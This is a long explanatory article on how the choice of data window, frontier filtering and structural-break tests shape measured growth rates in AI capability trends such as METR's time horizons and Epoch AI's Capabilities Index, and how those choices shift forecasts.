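# Does the persistence of AI capability trends depend on the data window?

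## What does it mean for an AI capability trend to persist?

An AI capability trend is a line fitted to the ability scores of successive AI models, plotted against their release dates. Forecasters extend such lines to estimate what AI systems will be able to do in later years, which assumes that something about the past will persist. People use "persist" to describe either a departure from the line or the line's slope. A departure occurs when a new model scores well above the line, and the gain may last or turn out to be temporary. The slope may stay the same for years or change. Conclusions about both can depend on the data window, which is the range of release dates, and so the set of models, that the analyst includes in the fit.

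### Two series long enough to show a trend

AI models are usually tested on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored from 0% to 100%. A single benchmark is poor for tracking a trend. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, explains that bad and extremely bad models both score 0%, and good and extremely good models both score 100%, so a benchmark can distinguish models only when their scores fall in between. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) report in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. In their examples, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is far better than its predecessor GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The much later o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an easy test of common-sense reasoning.

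Two series get round this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, uses tasks of very different lengths. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, which take a person anything from one second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the average time of the successful attempts became the task's length (for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it). Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. For each model the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1:

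P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task, measured in skilled-human working time, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the time horizon is the task length at which the model has exactly a 50% chance of success.

The trend comes from a second step, which fits a straight line to log h against release date. A straight line on a log scale means exponential growth, with a doubling time of log 2 divided by the slope. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. The line fitted to frontier models released between 2019 and 2025 gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

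METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works alone for two hours. The same page describes values above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks. If the sample happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI models given their length, every model's horizon will be too long, but the slope of the trend will stay roughly the same. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope more than any single model's horizon.

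The other series is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, another logistic curve:

expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C is the capability of the model (its ECI), D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise once capability nears difficulty. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. On ARC-AGI, with a steep slope of 0.21, a rise in ECI from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 25% to 72%. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, the same rise lifts it only from 39% to 59%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. Models tested on both an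 easy and a hard benchmark link the two, so two models can be placed on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

Epoch AI sets the arbitrary scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A growth rate in ECI points therefore has no meaning by itself, but Epoch AI considers changes in the rate meaningful because they indicate faster or slower progress. When the index launched, about five points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Because the scores are fitted jointly, new results can slightly shift the scores of old models. The estimation does not use release dates, so if scores rise in a straight line over time, the method did not impose that trend.

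### Why analysts keep only frontier models

Analysts usually measure capability trends using only frontier models, those that scored higher than every earlier model when they came out. Most new models don't meet this standard. Some are small and cheap by design, and others come from companies that are catching up. A trend line through all of them would mix progress in the best systems with changes in what companies choose to release. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes the frontier filter as the default in earlier work by both Epoch AI and METR. In the ECI data of 1 September 2026, for instance, Claude Fable 5 joins the frontier in June with 162.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1) and Claude Opus 5 (161.6), both released in July, are excluded because they scored lower.

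The filter excludes many models. Epoch AI had scores for more than 200 models in that data set and fitted its two trend lines to 23 of them: 13 reasoning models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and 10 others. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models for its revised task suite, 11 of which had set a record. It skipped some others because they were far from the frontier and unlikely to change the trend.

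A series of record scores can only go up. If measurement error makes a model look better than it is, the model enters the series and raises the score that later models must beat, while a model underrated by the same amount may never appear. Frequent releases can also distort the trend, because a period with many small updates contributes many points and can look like faster progress. Epoch AI checked for this by interpolating between records, so that every day counts equally, and by replacing the records with the main numbered releases of three large companies. Its broad conclusions about acceleration held under both checks.

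### Two ways a departure can behave

Let y(t) be the frontier score at time t, either the ECI or the logarithm of the time horizon. Statisticians have two standard models for a series that rises over time, both with a steady growth rate b.

In a trend-stationary series, the scores fluctuate around a fixed line:

y(t) = a + b·t + u(t)

The departure u(t) may last for a while, but it dies out. In the simplest version, u(t) = r·u(t−1) + e(t), where e(t) is a new random shock and r is the share of the old departure that survives one period. In this setting, r must be at least 0, and it must be below 1 for the departure to die out. MATILDA's *Deterministic versus stochastic trends*, an online guide to time-series methods, also gives this equation.

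In a random walk with drift there is no fixed line to return to:

y(t) = y(t−1) + b + e(t)

When r = 1, each period adds the average step b and a shock to the previous value. Adding these up from the start gives y(t) = y(0) + b·t + e(1) + e(2) + … + e(t), so every shock stays in the sum permanently.

Suppose, for illustration, that the line rises 15 points a year and the newest model is 6 points above it. In a year the line will be 15 points higher, but the newest model already has 6 of those points. If r = 0, we should expect the next frontier score to lie on the line, so the frontier's expected gain over the year is 15 − 6 = 9 points. If r = 0.5, half the lead remains, and the expected gain is 15 − 6 + 3 = 12. If r = 1, the whole lead remains, and the expected gain is the full 15. In general, the expected gain is 15 − 6·(1 − r).

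For a forecast k years ahead, the expected gain is 15k − 6·(1 − r^k). The most that a fading departure can ever take away is the original 6 points, which matter a lot for next year's forecast and rather little for one ten years out. Uncertainty works the other way round. If the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of s, the standard deviation of the forecast error is s·√((1 − r^(2k)) / (1 − r²)) for a trend-stationary series, and this levels off. For the random walk it is s·√k, which grows without limit. With s = 3 points:

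| Share r that survives a year | Expected gain, 1 year | Expected gain, 3 years | Forecast error, 1 year | Forecast error, 3 years | Forecast error, 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 39 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 39.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 1 (random walk with drift) | 15 | 45 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 9.0 |

These figures are for a known slope. In practice the analyst has to estimate the slope, and any error in that estimate adds to the forecast error in every row, more so for forecasts further ahead.

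Successive reasoning-model records in the ECI data are 16 to 104 days apart, so r, which is a yearly figure, has to be converted to these shorter gaps. With r = 0.5 per year, about 84% of a departure remains after three months, so over a gap that short a fading departure looks much like a permanent one.

Published forecast bands often have one of these assumptions built in, unstated. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year, with a 90% band that is 8 points wide in June 2026 and about 10 points wide at the start of 2027. The band widens because the estimated line is uncertain. The scatter of models around the line does not accumulate, which amounts to assuming r = 0. If departures from the line lasted, the band should widen faster, but the central forecast would barely change because Claude Fable 5, the last record in that data set, was only half a point above the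 line.

A straight line can fit a series well even when the series has no underlying trend, so a good fit is not evidence for the trend-stationary description. Silva Lopes (2025), in *On a Definition of Trend*, simulated random walks with no drift, fitted straight lines to them and applied the textbook test of whether the slope is zero. The test should have wrongly found a trend in 5% of the simulations. It did so in 77% of them with 30 observations and in 96% with 1,000. Shocks to a random walk never fade, so they carry the series far from its starting point, and a line through the result looks convincing. Telling the two descriptions apart takes tests designed for that purpose, which also have problems with short series.

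### A lasting departure is not a lasting slope

Slope persistence means that the growth rate b stays the same, whatever happens to individual departures from the trend. It is separate from r, and a series can have either one without the other.

Whether a lead over the trend lasts is a separate question from whether the growth rate lasts. If r = 0 and the trend line rises 15 points a year indefinitely, no lead over the line lasts, but the growth rate is stable. In a random walk whose average step drops from 15 points a year to 8, a model that was 6 points ahead before the drop raises the series by 6 points permanently, even though the growth rate has fallen. A forecaster who argued that the 6-point gain would last would be right, but would overshoot by 7 points a year if they extrapolated the old rate.

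The two are easy to confuse because a single year of data often cannot separate them. In the earlier example of a model 6 points above its line, suppose the frontier gains only 9 points the following year. Either the slope is still 15 points a year and the lead has vanished, or the lead has lasted and growth has slowed to 9 points a year. Both readings fit that year perfectly. For the year after, the first implies a gain of 15 points and the second another 9, but even then a shock of a few points could make them hard to tell apart.

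The same problem arises when progress beats a forecast. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the frontier as it stood at the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and found that it would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Reasoning models set every record after that. The underestimate could come from a one-off jump that lasted, a steeper slope, or both. The distinction hardly matters over the next few months, but over five years a jump still adds only the same few points, while a steeper slope adds more every year.

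### What "a longer window" can mean

People arguing about data windows often contrast a "long" record with a "short" one. Three changes can make a record longer in this loose sense, and each affects the estimated slope differently.

- **An earlier start** brings in older models. It helps if the same growth rate held throughout. If the rate has changed, the fit averages an old rate with a new one, and more data can move the estimate further from the current rate. METR's doubling time, for example, is about 196 days with a 2019 start and 89 days with a 2024 start.
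- **A longer span** means more time between the first and last model. An earlier start lengthens the span, but so does waiting for new releases, which adds no old data.
- **More models within the same span** means a denser record of the same period. An analyst can get this by relaxing the frontier filter or by measuring models that earlier work skipped.

How much a longer span, or more models in the same span, improves a trend estimate depends on whether departures from the trend last. Suppose 12 models, spread evenly over two years, scatter independently around a fixed line with a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the estimated slope is then roughly 1 point a year. Doubling the number of models over the same two years reduces it to about 0.7, while spreading the original 12 over four years reduces it to about 0.5, so a longer span helps more here than additional models.

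For a random walk, the extra models do not improve the estimate of the average step. The best estimate is the last score minus the first, divided by the time between them, because the scores in between cancel out. With yearly shocks of 3 points, the standard error is 3 divided by the square root of the number of years, or about 2.1 points a year after two years and 1.5 after four.

Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025 and said they had low confidence in the trend fitted to them. Measuring more models from those months would reduce the noise from independent scatter, but the record would still span less than a year and a half.

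## How much does the measured growth rate depend on where the data start and end?

In January 2026 METR published doubling times based on its revised task suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), for three start dates. All three windows end with Claude Opus 4.5, which came out on 24 November 2025.

| Window starts in | Doubling time | METR's interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | none published | 3.6-fold |
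| 2023 | 130.8 days | 107–161 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | none published | 17-fold |

The last column is calculated from METR's doubling times. Measured in doublings per year, growth is more than twice as fast when the data start in 2024 as when they start in 2019.

The 2019 window mixes two task suites because METR kept its older estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of rerunning them on the new tasks. This was partly because these models would have needed large changes to the software that lets a model use tools. The 2024 window has only about nine models, since two of the 11 record-setters on TH1.1 are versions of GPT-4 from 2023.

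METR computed the interval for the 2023 start by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and the models' attempts at them, and refitting the line each time. Every draw used the same set of models. The interval therefore reflects how much the doubling time might change with different tasks, but not the scatter of models around the line or the choice of start date.

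Errors in the human working times appear to matter much less than the start date. METR treats the length of each task as exactly known, although some tasks have only a few successful human attempts and others have none. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through to the final trend, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The check did not test whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which would make the recorded lengths of those tasks too short and could change the doubling time.

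The same pattern appears in offensive cybersecurity. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research applied METR's method to this field, with ten professional security experts taking part. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

While preparing METR's original paper, Kwa and colleagues first measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 on tasks that take a person at least a minute. Their trend for this period, to which they later added two models from 2025, had a doubling time of about six months. When they kept only the 2024 models, the doubling time fell to about three months, and they concluded that no extrapolation from these data would be robust. So they wrote 66 very short tasks that let them measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and extend the trend back to 2019.

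In the first version of the paper (March 2025), the growth rates for 2023–2025 and 2019–2025 agreed to within 11%. In the current version, the recent rate is about 20% faster (a doubling time of 172 days rather than 207), which Kwa and colleagues still consider within the margin of error. On TH1.1, the same comparison gives a gap of 50%. METR's older suite gives a gap of only 18% for models up to late 2025, so much of the widening came with the change of tasks.

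### Why a long window responds slowly to a change

A fitted line averages the growth rates within its window, but it does not weight them equally. Suppose that models arrive at even intervals. Let s run from 0 at the start of the window to 1 at the end, let y(s) be the score (here the logarithm of the time horizon), and let g(s) be its growth rate at that point. The least-squares line, the one with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points, has the slope

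fitted slope = 12 · ∫ (s − ½) · y(s) ds = ∫ 6s(1 − s) · g(s) ds

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The second form follows from the first through integration by parts. The weight 6s(1 − s) is zero at both ends of the window and highest in the middle. A spurt of growth in the middle lifts the whole second half of the data above the first half, which tilts the line strongly. A spurt just before the end lifts only the last few points. The latest growth, which a forecaster would most like to know about, therefore counts for very little.

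If the growth rate changed once, at a fraction k of the way through the window, adding up the weights before that point gives

weight of the old growth rate = k²(3 − 2k)

If the growth rate changed in spring 2024, k is about 0.76 for a window from the start of 2019 to late November 2025. The old rate then gets about 85% of the weight in the measured rate and the new rate only 15%, although the new rate held for almost a quarter of the window. Starting the window in 2023 lowers the old rate's weight to 40%, and starting it in 2024 lowers it to 5%.

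With these weights, a drop in the doubling time from about 250 days to about 86 days in spring 2024 would roughly reproduce the pattern in METR's table. Evenly spaced data would give 196, 116 and 89 days for the three windows, compared with METR's 196, 131 and 89. A gradual acceleration would also make later windows look faster, so this match can't establish a sudden change without a formal test.

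Real releases are unevenly spaced. In general, the weight on the growth rate at a given date is proportional to three things multiplied together:

share of models before that date × share after it × gap between the average release dates of the two groups

In a hypothetical record similar to METR's, with three models between 2019 and 2022, two in 2023, and nine spread evenly from May 2024 to November 2025, the new growth rate gets about 22% of the weight instead of 15%. If companies had released 20 models in those last 18 months instead of nine, its weight would rise only to 25%. The few early models are so far from the average date that they largely determine the fitted line. A longer period at the new rate would change the line much more than additional models would.

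The results above assume a least-squares line. A random walk with drift uses only the first and last scores, so the start date affects the growth rate by determining which model comes first. On TH1.1, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. That is 6.5 doublings in 2.7 years, or one every 151 days. Starting instead with the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, gives almost the same number of doublings in eight fewer months, or one every 116 days.

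The windows also cover different ranges of task difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, using a flexible curve to convert human working time into difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but elsewhere it rises almost steadily with the logarithm of working time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Almost half the horizon doublings between November 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 happened below 30 minutes. A window that starts in 2024 includes much of this easier range, so its 89-day doubling time may understate how long doublings take at longer horizons.

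### What the start date does to a forecast

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one work-month, or 167 hours. They chose this length partly because new employees start to finish onboarding after about a month, so a system with this horizon might be able to learn the background knowledge a job requires.

Going from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 167 hours takes a 31-fold increase, or about five doublings. Counting forward from its release date:

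- At the rate since 2019, AI systems reach the work-month around July 2028.
- The rate since 2023 gives September 2027.
- The rate since 2024 gives February 2027.

These dates are calculated from METR's January 2026 figures. On 3 March 2026, according to its update log, METR corrected a mistake in the regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting the curves. The correction probably has little effect on these dates unless it also changed the growth rate. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon were 20% too long, for instance, the dates would be one to two months later. The dates are also projected from the newest model rather than the fitted line, which assumes that any lead the model has over the line will last.

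The choice of start date moves the forecast by almost a year and a half, more than the large uncertainty about the newest model does. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. At the 2023 rate, the upper end puts the work-month in April 2027 and the lower end in January 2028, a spread of nine months.

Kwa and colleagues give a similar example based on o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At a doubling time of 218 days, a work-month horizon would arrive about 4.8 years after o1's release. It would arrive one doubling, or 0.6 years, later if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

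### How new models change the estimate

The end date can also change the estimate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI systems for the government, uses a set of cybersecurity tasks in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. It measures each model's time horizon at 80% success instead of 50%, and limits the model to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* repeated the figure for some cyber tasks. In February 2026 AISI revised its estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied annual growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold.

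The fall in the fitted doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 isn't a clean measurement of acceleration over the three months of data added between the two estimates. If both windows started in September 2024 and models arrived evenly, the formula above gives those three months only about 8% of the weight. For those months alone to produce the fall, the horizon would have had to double about every 26 days, which is hard to believe. A one-off jump to a little over three times the expected horizon would also produce it. The two windows may also have started on different dates. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, dates the 4.7-month trend from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 but gives no start date for the November estimate.

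Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then scored far above both trends. AISI considers it unclear whether they are an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. This is hard to settle because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the token cap. AISI could therefore tell that the model was better than its predecessors, but not how far its abilities extended beyond 12-hour tasks.

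AISI also checked whether its 4.7-month doubling time depended on any single model. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out one model at a time, but each of these tests kept almost the whole window. The earlier estimate of eight months is far outside this range, so changes to the data and the window can matter more than leaving out a single model.

A later window doesn't always give faster growth. AISI fitted a trend to METR's 80% horizons, starting with o1-preview, the first reasoning model, from September 2024. It found a doubling time of 4.2 months (about 128 days), or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Both are longer than the 89 days METR found for the window since 2024, which starts earlier. The comparison is imperfect because AISI used a different success rate and newer data, but METR reports very similar trends at 50% and 80% success, so the success rate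 alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

The newest models are also the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader from two months earlier. But Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy." The interval was so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving too few failures to show where its ability ended.

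Applied to Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, about two and a half months earlier, the three growth rates give predictions of roughly 7, 8 and 9.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate of 12 hours is above all three predictions, but they are all well inside its interval. The estimate therefore suggests faster progress but doesn't rule out even the slowest rate.

An error in the last score changes the estimated doubling time more in a short window. Suppose the last model's horizon in the 14-model example above was measured at twice its true length. In the window since 2019, this would shorten a doubling time of 196 days to about 193. In the window since 2024, which contains only the last nine models, it would shorten 89 days to about 82. The short window excludes the earlier growth rate, but its estimate depends more on the latest scores, which METR can measure least well.

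Where a window ends also depends on which models the testers have evaluated. METR warns that its tracker isn't a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR sometimes skips a release. In August 2026 the tracker still had no horizon for GPT-5.5, one of the two models that had broken AISI's cyber trend. METR had added the other, Mythos Preview, in May. METR's capability update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), returns to the measurement problem, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

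## Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

The growth rate in METR's data is higher when the window starts later, which suggests that progress sped up, but a few models above the trend at the end of a short record could produce the same pattern by chance. To test for a change in the trend, econometricians compare one straight line with two lines that meet at a break, the date when the slope changes. They check whether the two lines fit the data better by more than chance would explain.

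### How a break test works

Two joined lines have the equation

y(t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T)

where T is the break date. Before T the last term is zero and growth is b per year. After T, growth is b + c. Suppose the analyst knows T in advance, for instance because a new law took effect that day. They can then fit one line and two joined lines, add up the squared errors of each fit (S₁ for one line, S₂ for two) and calculate

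F = (S₁ − S₂) / (S₂ / (n − 3))

with n the number of models. This is a version of the Chow test. If the slope never changed, F exceeds about 3.8 in only 5% of long records.

For AI trends nobody knows T in advance, so analysts try many dates and keep the one that fits best, which is also the one with the largest F. Each extra date makes it more likely that random scatter will look like a break. If models arrive evenly and scatter independently around a single line, searching the middle 80% of the record raises the false positive rate from 5% to roughly 20%. Picking the date by eye from a chart has a similar effect. The analyst would have to require an F of about 6.8 to bring the rate back to 5%.

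Quandt proposed the searched version of the test in 1960, and Andrews worked out its general theory in 1993, according to *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018). How far the threshold has to rise depends on what may change at the break and how many dates the analyst tries. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, recommends leaving the first and last 15% of the sample out of the search, because estimates from a handful of points are misleading. The test therefore has little power to detect recent changes, including the breaks people have claimed since late 2025.

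Short records need a further correction. Hansen tested for a break in an equation that forecasts US economic growth, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The adjusted thresholds for large samples gave a p-value of 0.008, which looks like strong evidence of a break. He then simulated many series with no break, ran the whole search on each, and counted how often the result was at least as extreme. This raised the p-value to 0.106, which is not significant. His record had about 200 quarters, while the AI series have fewer than 20 frontier models.

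Many analysts of AI trends use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead:

BIC = n·ln(S/n) + k·ln(n)

Here S is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of parameters, and the preferred fit is the one with the lower BIC. One line has two parameters, and two joined lines have four, including the break date. The joined lines must therefore reduce S enough to offset the penalty for the extra parameters, but that penalty is rather light when the break date is chosen by search. With 17 evenly spaced models and no break, the joined lines would still have the lower BIC around 15% of the time.

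### The break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI searched for a change in the growth rate of frontier ECI scores between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 break dates on the 17 frontier models, and the best fit put the break at 8 April 2024. The frontier rose 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it. The BIC, for which lower is better, was 50.4 with one line and 47.0 with two.

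Epoch AI also bootstrapped the set of models, and the joined lines had the lower BIC in about 80% of 2,000 samples. The 90% intervals were 6 to 11 points a year for the early rate, 13 to 18 for the later one, and March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date. The later rate was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the early one. These samples come from a record that already contains the apparent break, so they show how much the break depends on particular models, but not how often such a break would appear by chance.

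A rough check using Epoch AI's published scores gives an F statistic of 10 for a break in April 2024. If that had been the only date considered, an F this large would occur by chance in about 0.7% of records with no break. Allowing for the search across dates raises this to about 4%, so the break remains statistically significant, but only narrowly. The calculation also assumes that the scatter around the trend is independent and the same size throughout. If departures from the trend last, as in a random walk, false breaks are more common.

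The early rate is also based on very little data. Only six of the 17 models came out before the break date, and four of those appeared within 100 days, between December 2021 and March 2022. Epoch AI warns that ECI scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. GPT-3.5's score of 118.6, for example, has an interval from 104 to 122. Epoch AI says that excluding the models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions, but doing so leaves only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus before the break.

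Joined lines also can't represent a sudden jump. The table compares Epoch AI's fit with three alternatives, calculated from the same 17 scores. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024.

| Fit | Points per year before | Points per year after | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 10.9 | 10.9 | 237 |
| Joined lines, break on 8 April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 138 |
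| Joined lines, break on 12 September 2024 | 9.1 | 16.8 | 159 |
| Jump of 7.1 points on 12 September 2024, slope unchanged | 8.8 | 8.8 | 161 |

A one-time jump with no change in the growth rate fits these data almost as well as a steeper slope starting on the same day. So even though two joined lines fit better than one, that does not by itself show that the slope changed.

Newer scores make the ECI evidence for a steeper slope stronger than the original break test alone would suggest. In the ECI data of 1 September 2026, the frontier gained almost 26 points between o1-mini in September 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. At 8.8 points a year, it would have gained about 15. Some of the excess came from o1, which scored six points more than o1-mini three months later, but even counting from o1, the frontier rose more than 13 points a year. A single jump in September 2024 can't explain growth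 that stayed this fast for the year and a half after o1.

Epoch AI found a smaller and later change in METR's time horizon, which grew 40% faster from October 2024. It used horizons from METR's original task suite, on which estimates from long and short windows also differed less than on TH1.1.

### How quickly could a test detect a doubling?

Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the ECI, also found a break in April 2024. Growth became 1.95 times as fast, rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on their scale, or from roughly 8.4 to 16.4 points a year on the ECI scale. Their estimate and Epoch AI's come from largely the same benchmark results and use nearly the same method, so the agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

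They also asked how soon their method would notice if progress doubled in speed. To find out, they simulated a world in which they knew the answer:

1. They made model capabilities rise along a straight line that suddenly became steeper, for instance at the start of 2027, and added random noise. Benchmark difficulties rose at a steady rate. A typical simulation had 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years.
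2. They "tested" each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept only scores between 5% and 95%.
3. They estimated capabilities from these scores alone, fitted two joined lines to the frontier models, and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the two slopes passed a set threshold.

The method detected a doubling within two to three months when noise was moderate and all models accelerated. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

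Ho and colleagues then ran the same procedure on simulations with no acceleration. It falsely reported one in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would multiply the odds of one by only about 2.6 (1 divided by 0.38), raising a 50% probability to about 72%. They recommend treating a positive result as a reason to investigate. The historical increase of 1.95 times was just below their threshold of 2.

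Fast detection also depends on having a lot of data. The simulation adds 60 models a year, or 10 to 15 every two to three months. METR's TH1.1 record had only 14 models over nearly seven years, so a test on time horizons would take much longer to reach the same confidence.

### Separate lines for reasoning models

Epoch AI estimates from the September 2026 data that scores rose 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. These rates differ from the earlier 15 and 8 because Epoch AI split the models by type instead of by date. The line for other models runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so it overlaps with the reasoning line for more than five months, and the two lines don't have to meet. Each type also has its own records, so GPT-4.5's 137.6 points count as a record for non-reasoning models even though o1 had already scored 142.7. Epoch AI also left out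 all models from before 2023.

The figure of 6 points a year depends heavily on GPT-4. The next model on that line, Claude 3 Opus, came out almost a year later and scored only 0.3 points more. If the window starts with Claude 3 Opus, the remaining nine models' scores rise by about 11 points a year. Starting right after a slow year favours a high estimate, so 11 isn't necessarily a better figure than 6. But it shows that non-reasoning models improved quickly during 2024, and that the contrast between reasoning and non-reasoning models is partly due to GPT-4's score alone.

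*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, which Epoch AI published in April 2026, compared more kinds of curve on more measures. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon on TH1.1, and two indexes, one built from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2. Epoch AI prepared each data set in four ways: frontier models only, the main numbered releases, interpolated records, and the best score available on each day. It then fitted eight curves to each version and compared them mainly by how well they predicted scores over the following six months.

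Separate lines for reasoning and other models performed best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep as that of other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the current growth rate. The broad result held for all four ways of preparing the data.

The three measures aren't independent tests, though, because they cover many of the same models, and several of the mathematics benchmarks are also used to calculate the ECI. METR's horizons add the most new information, since they come from METR's own tasks.

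WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because the test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and AI companies haven't focused their recent training on working under such limits.

The record may also be too short to reveal a break, because it covers only about a year before the first reasoning models. Suppose six models spread over that year scatter around their trend line with a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the early slope would then be about 2.4 points a year, so a true rate of 8 points a year could easily be estimated as anything from 3 to 13, and an increase to 15 might not stand out. The lack of a break in WeirdML V2 is therefore only weak evidence that progress on it stayed steady.

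### Did reasoning models cause the change?

If reasoning models caused the acceleration, the break should fall in or after September 2024. Epoch AI's estimate of the break in the ECI is five months too early, with a 90% interval that ends in August 2024. Its estimate for METR's data is October 2024, which fits the explanation.

An independent analyst tested how firmly METR's data fix the date by removing a random 20% of the record-setting models, fitting the joined lines again, and repeating this a few thousand times. The resulting break dates were:

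| Percentile | Break date | Approximate calendar date |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 2023.00 | Start of January 2023 |
| 25th | 2024.14 | Late February 2024 |
| 50th (median) | 2024.31 | Late April 2024 |
| 75th | 2024.35 | Early May 2024 |
| 95th | 2024.36 | Mid-May 2024 |

Most of the dates fall in spring 2024, with a long tail back to the start of 2023. Each rerun keeps 80% of the models, so the dates vary less than they would with fresh data, and the true uncertainty is larger than their spread. The median is more than five months earlier than Epoch AI's estimate for the same measure. The median falls before the first reasoning models and Epoch AI's estimate falls after them, so the choice of data and method is enough to change which explanation seems to fit.

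Standard confidence intervals for break dates are often too narrow as well. Casini and Perron report that when the break is small, the usual intervals contain the true date less often than they should. Elliott and Müller's method has more accurate coverage, but its intervals can span the entire record. In Hansen's comparison of the two methods for the break in US growth forecasts, the usual 90% interval ran from 1979 to 1982, while Elliott and Müller's ran from 1981 to 2011.

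An early break date doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause, because fitting two lines that have to meet places the break too early if the change included a jump. On 12 September 2024, Epoch AI's separate line for reasoning models was at 137.3 points and its line for other models was at 132.6, a gap of 4.7. The reasoning line rises about 7.8 points a year faster, so extended backwards, the two lines meet about seven months earlier, in February 2024. An analyst who forced the lines to meet at the break would therefore tend to find one in early 2024, even if nothing had changed until September.

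There is still some reason to think faster progress began before reasoning models. Scores for non-reasoning models released between February and September 2024 rose at a rate of more than 10 points a year, from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus to 132.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. This period was short and followed a slow year, so the rise may partly reflect catching up.

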